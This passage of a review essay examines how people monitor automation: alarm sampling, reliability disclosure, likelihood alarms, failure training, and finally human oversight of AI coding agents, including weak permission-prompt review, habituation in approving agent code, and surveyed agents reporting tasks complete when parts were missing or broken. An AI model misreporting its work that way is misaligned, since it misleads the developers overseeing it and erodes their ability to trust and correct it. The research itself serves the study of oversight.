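Participants with highlighting alone had the most manual work and were by far the most likely to miss the failure. They seem to have relied on the highlighting to decide where to look, so when it left out a conflict, they had no other reason to examine the two aircraft involved. When the highlighting still worked, participants with both kinds of automation noticed the failure to resolve a conflict 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had no highlighting.

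Whether to add highlighting to a system that resolves conflicts therefore depends on how often highlighting and resolving fail together. If we take the averages at face value, highlighting lowers the share of missed failures by 8 percentage points when it works and raises it by 15 when it doesn't. It helps overall if it fails in fewer than about 35% of the cases in which resolving fails (8 ÷ (8 + 15)). Two functions that depend on the same radar data could easily fail together more often than that.

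### One check in twenty

Operators who check a reliable system only occasionally may be using their time well, but they have little chance of noticing when the system changes. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 1% to 5% without any outward sign, and the operator checks one output in twenty at random. Each check shows for certain whether the output was right.

| Outputs since the change | Errors among them, on average | Outputs checked | Chance of having found no error | The same chance if the rate had stayed at 1% |
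|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 1,200 | 60 | 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

After 400 outputs, the system has made about 20 errors, and more than a third of such operators have seen none of them. These operators have only seen the system pass another 20 checks, so they have reason to trust it slightly more than before.

Finding an error does not show that the system has become less reliable either, because it made errors before the change too. Exactly one error in 20 checks is only 2.3 times as likely at an error rate of 5% as at 1%. On Jeffreys's scale, a Bayes factor of that size is barely worth mentioning. An operator who thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of a decline would now put that chance at about 2%.

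The operator needs about 100 checks to tell a 1% error rate from a 5% one. Suppose the operator suspects a decline after finding at least four errors in 100 checks. This would happen about 2% of the time if the rate were still 1%, and about 74% of the time if it had risen to 5%. But an operator who checks one output in 20 needs 2,000 outputs to make 100 checks, which takes more than four eight-hour shifts at one output a minute. At a 5% error rate, the system will have made about 100 errors by then, and the operator will have seen about five of them. An operator who checked every output would have the same evidence after 100 outputs and about five errors.

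Even this assumes that the operator keeps count and knows what error rate to expect. In the smartphone inspection experiment described earlier, people checked every output and still often took dozens of trials to report a decline.

A good record also encourages operators to check less, much as use affects learning in Gao and Lee's model. If an operator who has found no errors for weeks starts checking only one output in fifty, the same 100 checks span 5,000 outputs. At an error rate of 5%, the system makes about 250 errors in that time, and the operator sees about five of them.

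## What helps operators judge a system they cannot watch closely?

If a system produces one output a minute and an operator checks one in fifty, 100 checks take more than ten eight-hour shifts. The system's manufacturer may already have made thousands of checks. Telling the operator the results takes almost none of the operator's attention, less than any other substitute for sampling. How well this works depends on which figure the operator gets.

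### Which reliability figure to disclose

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave 60 students different figures about the same threat detectors. The students did the drone task that Schuler and Yang used, in which they had to leave the tracking screen to check the photographs. Each student did 50 trials with a poorer detector and 50 with a better one. An on-screen message gave one group the share of all outputs that were correct. A second group saw the predictive values, which are the shares of alarms and of silences that are correct. A third saw the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate.

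| Figure | Poorer detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs that are correct | 74% | 90% |
| Alarms that are true | 54% | 78% |
| Silences that are correct | 92% | 97% |
| Threats that set off an alarm (hit rate) | 87% | 93% |
| Threat-free trials without an alarm (correct-rejection rate) | 69% | 89% |

The 74% figure is accurate overall but wrong for any single output. A student who applied it to each one would overestimate the accuracy of the poorer detector's alarms by 20 percentage points and underestimate the accuracy of its silences by 18.

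Hit and correct-rejection rates are even harder to use, because the student has to combine them with the share of trials that contain a threat. Du and colleagues did not tell the students that this share was 30%.

The groups differed most in what they did when the detector was silent:

| Group saw | Silences relied on unchecked, poorer detector | Silences relied on unchecked, better detector | Total score, poorer detector | Total score, better detector |
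|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

All three groups detected threats about equally well. The third group scored lower because its extra checks took time away from tracking.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as ideal rates of reliance. By that standard, someone whose detector is right in 92% of silences should check 8% of them. This is probability matching again, which is flawed because nobody can tell which 8% to check. Finding a missed threat earned at most 5 points, so a check during the poorer detector's silence gained less than 0.4 points on average. Schuler estimated that each check in this task lost almost 4 points. That is probably too high, but the best strategy was almost certainly never to check when the detector was silent. The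 students who saw predictive values still came closest to that strategy.

Neither trust nor the share of alarms that students followed without checking differed clearly between the groups. Every group received some figure, so the experiment cannot show how much better disclosing a figure is than giving none.

Predictive values hold only where threats are as common as they were in the test. If the poorer detector moved to a site where 3% of cases were threats, only about 8% of its alarms would be true, and an operator who still relied on the 54% figure would trust them far too much. A manufacturer can supply hit and correct-rejection rates for any site, but someone then has to work out the predictive values for each one.

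### A false-alarm rate for mine hunters

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It classified 83% of images correctly at both of its settings, but the types of error differed. In 100 images, half of them with a mine, one setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other 12 false alarms and 5 misses. The experimenters told one group which setting was in use and its false-alarm rate.

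The informed group trusted the aid more (p = 0.04). It also kept roughly the same standard for reporting a mine at both settings, whereas the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid gave more alarms. Keeping the same standard was the better policy because mines were equally common throughout. But the informed group was no better at telling mines from other objects. Both groups were right about 81% to 82% of images with the aid, compared with 84% in their second block without it.

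The figures themselves probably don't explain the rise in trust. The script gave the aid's false-alarm rate as 12% or 24% of "the trials", but these percentages applied only to images without a mine. A participant taking this literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were, and at the higher setting would have thought that 42% of alarms were false instead of 21%. Trust also did not differ clearly between the two settings. Participants seem to have trusted the aid more because someone had explained it to them, and Knocton and colleagues suggest that knowing the false-alarm rate was adjustable gave participants some idea of how the aid worked.

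### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

Even a correct predictive value describes only the average alarm. A reading far above the detector's threshold is usually much more likely to come from a real fault than one just above it, but an ordinary alarm gives the same signal for both. A likelihood alarm distinguishes them by adding a second, higher threshold. Readings between the two thresholds set off a warning, such as an amber light, and readings above both set off a full alarm.

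Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested such a system on 60 people in the chemical plant simulation described earlier. Half had an ordinary detector with one kind of alarm. The other half's detector had the same first threshold, so it signalled equally often, but it split its 68 signals per block into 52 warnings and 16 alarms. Fourteen of the alarms were true. In each half, only some participants could check the containers.

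| Signal | Followed, no check possible | Followed unchecked, check possible | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Likelihood system: alarm | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Likelihood system: warning | 31% | 1% | 92% |

When people could not check whether a signal was true, those with the likelihood system made fewer wrong decisions than those without it. When they could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but those with the likelihood system spent less time checking and so completed more orders in their other task. The cry-wolf effect persisted with the likelihood system but shifted to the amber warnings, which were the signals least likely to be true. People who could not check ignored more than two-thirds of these warnings.

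The likelihood system also changed which of the detector's signals people checked. At the rates in the table, they checked about 48 warnings in a block but only 6 alarms. Six checks are too few to reliably reveal that alarms have become less accurate. If the share of true alarms had dropped from 88% to 60%, an operator who checked six would have found at most one false alarm about 23% of the time. The attention saved therefore depends on the grades staying accurate, which operators who check so few alarms are poorly placed to judge.

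People trusted the likelihood system more than the ordinary one. When they could check signals, however, their trust in the likelihood system declined during the block, while trust in the ordinary system rose slightly. Wiczorek and Manzey think this may be because people mostly checked warnings, which were the signals most often false, and so judged the whole system by its least certain outputs.

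Alarm systems with more stages may help operators further. In Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, people made fewer wrong decisions with a four-stage system than with a three-stage or binary one.

### When the grades add little

The value of grading depends on how often the detector is unsure. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared ordinary and likelihood alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30% of bags held a forbidden item. The system was right about 70%, 80% or 90% of all bags. Zhou's settings imply that a bag with each message had this chance of containing a forbidden item:

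| Message | 70% system | 80% system | 90% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: "Danger" | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| Ordinary: "Safe" | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| Likelihood: "Danger" | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| Likelihood: "Warning" | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| Likelihood: "Possible safe" | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Likelihood: "Safe" | 9% | 5% | 2% |

The two middle messages mean almost the same thing at every level of reliability, but a less reliable system gives them much more often. The 70% system gave one of them for 64 bags in 100, and the 90% system for 16.

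Zhou used d′, the standard index of sensitivity in signal detection, to measure how well people distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones. It is 0 for guessing and rises as hits become more common relative to false alarms. With the 90% system, people did clearly better with ordinary alarms than with likelihood alarms. Their average d′ with likelihood alarms was 1.87, below the system's own 2.56, so they must often have overruled it when it was right. With the 70% and 80% systems, people's performance did not differ clearly between the two kinds of alarm.

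Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable systems and ordinary alarms for highly reliable ones. The experiment supports only the advice about highly reliable systems, and only weakly, because each level of reliability had just six participants. The advice about less reliable systems rests on interviews and trust ratings. Only one of the 15 comparisons of trust was significant, and chance alone would produce at least one significant result about half the time if the comparisons were independent.

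Participants at Zhou's checkpoint also had only one task. In the chemical plant, when people could check the alarms, likelihood alarms helped them mainly by freeing time for other work. An operator who has to work a joystick as well might therefore gain from a likelihood alarm even at 90% reliability.

### Practising with failures

Disclosure and likelihood alarms give operators information they would otherwise have to collect, while training with failures gets operators to collect more of it themselves.

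In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something failed, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure these students knew about both misses.

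The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. Between alarms, those who had experienced misses opened the system's readings 19 times a minute, while those who had only been warned opened them 14 times. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of the students with experience of misses overlooked it, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. At the next miss, the figures were 18% and 22%. The warned students apparently learned more from experiencing one miss than from the warning.

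The aid detected the last fault but gave a wrong diagnosis, a kind of problem neither group had met before. About 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, with little difference between the groups. Throughout the session, both groups had looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses in training. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the readings more between alarms.

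Treating the two functions separately is reasonable, since an aid that misses some faults may still correctly diagnose the ones it detects. Lee and See call this separation specificity. But it limits training, because trainers can demonstrate only the failures they already know about.

A failure outside training can also have this effect. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students worked with a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Of the students who had already seen it fail, 4.5% accepted this diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

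Reichenbach and colleagues followed students' trust and checking over the longer sessions. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered over the aid's next 20 or so correct diagnoses, but the students did not check less as their trust returned. Those who had seen the early failure looked at 97% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 92% among those who had not.

Looking at the right readings did not always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had just seen. This is direct evidence that an operator can look at the data and still learn nothing from them, which the load experiments could only suggest. Clicks and dwell time can therefore overstate how much evidence an operator has.

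### Showing how the automation decides

Designers can also try to make the automation's reasoning visible. The extra display then competes for the attention it is meant to save.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested a display that shows operators what triggers the automation. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four ten-minute blocks of a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in which automation could take over any of the four tasks. A model estimated their workload from moment to moment, and the automation stepped in when the estimate crossed a threshold. In two of the blocks, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds, while in the other two the aviators saw only a switch for each task.

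Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and worsened multitasking and system monitoring, and they recommend hiding it by default and showing it in training or on request. However, their published averages show better multitasking and monitoring with the panel. They reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean a higher workload. With the original signs restored, the average multitasking score is 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, and the average monitoring score is 67.5 with it and 65.2 without it. These were the only two of ten workload measures on which the panel made a clear difference. Aviators rated their workload about the same, at 61 out of 100, with or without the panel. Unless the signs in the published table are wrong, the study does not show that the panel overloaded the aviators.

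The panel may still have had a drawback. The experimenters sometimes froze the simulation and asked questions, such as which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Aviators scored 0.70 out of 1 on questions of this kind with the panel and 0.78 without it. On questions about what would happen next, they scored 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it. Vogl and colleagues describe both results as favouring the simpler display, even though the second set of scores was higher with the panel.

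Aviators could not have learned from the panel how reliable the automation was, because the panel showed why the automation took over a task but not how well it then did the task. They did not rate their understanding of the system higher with the panel, and their trust did not clearly change. Trust depended more on whether the aviators themselves decided when to hand over a task, but the evidence for this was mainly how long they looked at automated tasks, which is an unreliable measure of trust.

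### A better estimate or a different level of trust?

None of these studies reports whether operators ended up with a more accurate idea of how often the system was right. Du et al. and Reichenbach et al. both asked for reliability ratings but did not report them, so the next best evidence is how operators behaved.

The evidence for improved judgement is strongest for likelihood alarms. People followed nearly all the alarms but less than a third of the warnings, so they were distinguishing between outputs that differed in reliability. There is similar evidence that predictive values improved judgement when the detector was silent, since students checked less where checking was a waste of time, without trusting the detector more. Both aids gave operators better information about whether to believe the system, without requiring extra sampling.

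Telling the mine hunters the false-alarm rate mostly changed their trust. Their trust rose even though their instructions were misleading, which is a reason not to judge any form of disclosure by trust ratings. The same caution applies to telling operators which task to put first, which may change their trust but gives them no information about the system.

Practice with failures improved detection but did not necessarily improve operators' estimates of the aid's reliability, and could make them worse. Trainees who see the aid miss two of ten faults have reason to think it catches 80%. That was close to its performance in the next session, when it caught 12 of 14. If the real system misses one fault in a thousand, the same training leaves operators greatly underestimating its reliability. They will then check more than its record justifies, but will also be more likely to notice the one fault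 it misses.

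## Do the laboratory findings hold for working operators, drivers and people who supervise AI agents?

Few of the systems in these experiments were nearly as reliable as one that misses a single fault in a thousand. About three in ten alarms from the signalling systems at Old Dominion were wrong, so a student encountered a dozen errors in 20 minutes, while an operator at work may wait months for one. Most participants were students who used the system for an hour or two, and a missed fault did them no real harm.

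Each of these differences could change the results. Someone who has used a system for years has had time to correct a mistaken first impression, and may have learned how the system works as well as how often it fails. Someone whose mistakes can injure people has a stronger reason to check the system than a student taking part for course credit. The evidence on experienced workers, drivers and software developers is more limited and less controlled than the laboratory evidence, and much of it concerns automation that acts by itself instead of raising alarms.

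### Signallers with years of experience

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British railway signallers at work. Signallers direct trains through a section of the network, mostly by supervising Automated Route Setting. This program sets routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict its decisions. If they expect a bad one, they can set the route themselves or switch the program off for part of the track.

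All the signallers had used the program for at least five years. A researcher sat with each of them for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded their activity every five seconds. Three signallers took part twice, which made 24 sessions.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Nothing related to signalling | 22% | 4% | 66% |

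Signallers at the same workstation faced nearly the same traffic, so Balfe and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the individual. But one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, even though the workstation was the same and trains ran smoothly on both days. A single session therefore doesn't reliably show a person's habits.

Even the signallers who monitored least kept returning to the screens, and nobody left the workstation for three minutes or more. They often sat back and watched, then sat up when they expected to have to act. This resembles the conditional sampling that Senders described, in which people look more closely when the last look suggested trouble.

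The signallers also rated 19 statements about the program. Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened most at their workstation with those who intervened least, and found that the two groups differed on seven statements. Those who intervened least agreed more that they understood how the program works and why it makes its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more overall. The groups differed on only one of the six statements about its reliability and competence.

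Performance may still have mattered to the signallers. All of them agreed that the program works well in normal conditions, so their answers on that point could not distinguish one group from another. After five years, they had probably seen enough of its results to agree on them, and so differed mainly in their understanding of the program. In Lee and See's terms, process-based trust varied more than performance-based trust.

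The groups had only eight and five members, and the signallers rated their own understanding instead of taking a test. It is also unclear which is cause and which is effect. Signallers who understand the program may see less need to intervene, but those who leave it alone also get more chances to see what it does.

Trust did not differ detectably between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little. With eight people in one group and six in the other, average trust would have had to differ by about 1.2 standard deviations to reach significance. The Old Dominion meta-analysis found a modest negative link between trust and looking, which could easily exist among signallers too.

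### Aviators who did not act on their stated trust

If trust governs how people use automation, people who report more trust should use it more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this with 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators did four five-minute trials of the MATB with automation available for all four tasks. The automation was set to about 70% accuracy in two trials and 90% in the other two.

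Aviators with a general tendency to trust automation also rated the automation they used higher on the Jian trust scale. Neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted it when prompted. The type of task was a better predictor, as aviators handed over the tasks that needed constant attention and mostly did the monitoring themselves. Over the 68 trials, they switched the automation on unprompted in 59 for the fuel task and 51 for tracking, but in only 24 for the gauges.

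Workload was also linked to whether aviators accepted the program's help, which it offered when their performance on a task fell too low. They rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they accepted and 15.9 when they declined. Their stated trust had no detectable link with acceptance, so busy aviators may have accepted more help without trusting the automation more.

The automation's accuracy made no detectable difference to its use. Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators found both levels of accuracy good enough, but five minutes may also have been too short for them to tell the two apart. With only 17 people, a correlation between general trust and use has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate link.

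### Drivers over five sessions

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over if it fails. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulator studies in which people drove a city route five times over 9 to 13 days. In the first study, the automation worked correctly until the final drive. In the second, it announced several times per drive that it could not handle a situation, such as certain left turns, and returned control to the driver four seconds later.

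In both studies, the automation failed without warning near the end of the fifth drive. It did not respond to a speed limit sign and kept heading for a construction barrier, while the display still showed it as active. A driver at 30 km/h had just under six seconds between the sign and a collision.

| | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust over the five drives | 3.54 | 3.21 |
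| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced announced limits reacted sooner (p = 0.039). If we picked one driver at random from each group, the one who had experienced limits would react sooner about two times in three. This agrees with the complacency experiments, in which people caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability never changed.

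Nkusi and colleagues conclude that the limits calibrated drivers' trust. However, the second group already trusted the car less before its first test drive, when no limit had yet occurred. After that, the researchers detected no difference in how the two groups' trust developed. They had also recruited the groups about half a year apart instead of assigning people at random. More people in the second group drove every day (35%, compared with 14%), and by the final drive the group had taken over from the automation many times. Practice at driving and at taking over could explain the faster reactions without any difference in trust.

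Drivers' trust before each drive rose over the sessions in both groups, as performance-based trust did over three sessions in the MATB. Drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout. This may have stayed steady because the car warned them if they looked away for five seconds at once or for a total of ten seconds in any half minute.

Drivers can look away from the road for the same total time but in fewer, longer glances. In the group without limits, single glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though Nkusi and colleagues did not test this statistically. Even if the total stays at 20%, a longer glance uses up more of the six seconds in which a driver can respond.

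Drivers who experienced limits also spent more time looking at the instrument display, which Nkusi and colleagues count as better monitoring. But the display showed things such as the car's speed, the speed limit it had recognised and whether the automation was on. Drivers had to watch the road to see how the car was dealing with traffic and obstacles, and the display gave no warning in the final failure.

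### Risk that drivers can see

In Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek's *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), risk lowered trust. Forty people used a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway. They could watch videos while it drove but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their payment depended on how well the drive went.

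| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

This result is the reverse of the one in the MATB risk experiment by Sato and colleagues, where trust under load rose in the group that faced a threat. That threat gave the students more to lose if they did badly but did not change the signalling system. The drivers, however, saw the car swerve in bad weather, which is evidence that it was driving less well. Their lower trust may have been a reasonable response to how the car drove, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the car's performance from that of the rain or the money.

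Everyone also did the high-risk drive second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order could only have hidden the effect, because trust usually grows with use. But a faultless first drive might have made the swerves in the second more alarming.

In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third on average, whether the first swerve came early or late. Among drivers who had the early swerves, trust was rising again 10 seconds after the second one ended and kept recovering over the next few ratings. They watched the road more when the failures began but soon returned to the video. The engineering students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, kept checking their aid as their trust recovered.

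Nobody could overlook a car leaving its lane, so these drivers could discover the errors without sampling anything. Their quick adjustment shows how people respond to failures they notice, whereas the construction barrier test measured whether people would notice a failure in time.

### Permission prompts and code

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands for a developer. The developer can check it before it acts, when it may ask permission to run a command or read a file, and after it has finished, by reviewing the code.

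*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. But 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and the careful code reviewers were almost as likely to do so as the others (61% and 67%). For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services.

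Self-reports can be wrong in either direction, but usage records also show that people approve nearly all permission prompts. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything out of habit.

A careful reviewer may still approve almost every command. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. As with checking an alarm, reading each prompt is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves on average. If reading takes 10 seconds and a harmful command destroys an hour's work, reading is worthwhile only if more than one prompt in 360 is harmful. If the command destroys a 40-hour week of work, the threshold falls to one in 14,400.

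Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer. During a coding session, they replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company used these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review is weak. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not harm their own projects. And if people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, part of the decline during a session occurred because fewer slow clickers remained. Still, the prompt put the dangerous command in front of the testers and required a decision, and most of them approved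 it. In the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, 34% of participants noticed the automation's single miss, although nothing drew their attention to it.

Permission prompts resemble alarms that are almost always false, because each one interrupts the developer and nearly all turn out to be harmless. The students in the chemical plant kept checking such alarms when they could, but checked far fewer once they had a second demanding task. Developers usually answer prompts in the middle of other work.

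### What happens with experience

Experienced users let AI agents run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

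Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The railway signallers work similarly, since their program also acts without their approval. But people who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session, so the difference does not necessarily mean that individuals changed.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 400 people over time, analysing 11,429 reviews in which they judged code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects during seven months of 2025.

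| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspected AI-written code less after many uneventful reviews. Their main evidence is that the number of comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rate rose most.

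But better code would have the same effect, because reviewers have less to say about code with fewer problems. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the companies updated their agents during 2025 and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date, but every reviewer gains experience over time, so the two are hard to separate.

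Eye movements alone would not settle the question either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Time spent looking overstates how much people check, as with the students who opened all the right readings but could not report them.

### Several agents at once

Developers have begun to run several agents in parallel, so they now spend time supervising that they would have spent waiting. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly work this way, usually with three sessions at once. The interviewees sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and sometimes lost track of which session was doing what.

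Developers can't read everything that coding agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which agents produced 34 to 47 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, while an adult reads about 5. A developer reading without a break could therefore read 11% to 16% of one agent's output while it is writing, or about 4% to 5% of the output of three agents writing at once. Agents pause to run tests, and much of their output isn't worth reading, but even developers who did nothing but read would have to choose what to sample.

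Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers a tool that helped them plan the work, recorded what each agent did and showed on a dashboard which agents needed attention. The developers still had to judge the agents' work themselves. They completed 63% more tasks per unit of time than with their usual tools and found it easier to keep track, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

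In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents during other tasks were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.24) and does not establish which came first. Developers may also accept more under load without trusting the agent more, as the aviators apparently did. Neither study measured whether people's error detection or trust changes with the number of agents they supervise.

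### Where the comparison with alarms breaks down

An alarm signals the same thing every time, so an operator can count how often it is right. An agent may do work as different as writing a test and redesigning a database, and an operator can learn little about one from its record on the other. Trust with high specificity would therefore differ between kinds of work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers gave agents a lot of autonomy in testing and 34% did so in planning. But the type of work explained only about 2% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 28%. The remaining 70% may include distinctions that individual developers make for their own reasons.

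Checking an agent's work also takes far longer than checking an alarm. A glance at a gauge takes half a second, while understanding unfamiliar code can take as long as writing it. Among the developers surveyed, 38% sometimes worked without an agent because guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. An operator nearly always has time to check an alarm, and workload mainly affects when and how often they do so, whereas fully checking an agent's work may use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

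Even a careful check may not show whether an agent's work is right. 51% of the developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, whereas a pointer at the end of its scale is unmistakable. Relying on the agent's report instead is unreliable, since 41% often saw agents report a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken.

When people miss errors while checking an agent's work, they overestimate its reliability. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs contain an error, and a developer reviews 40 outputs but recognises only half of the errors. The developer finds about two and concludes that the agent is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. More reviews of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.
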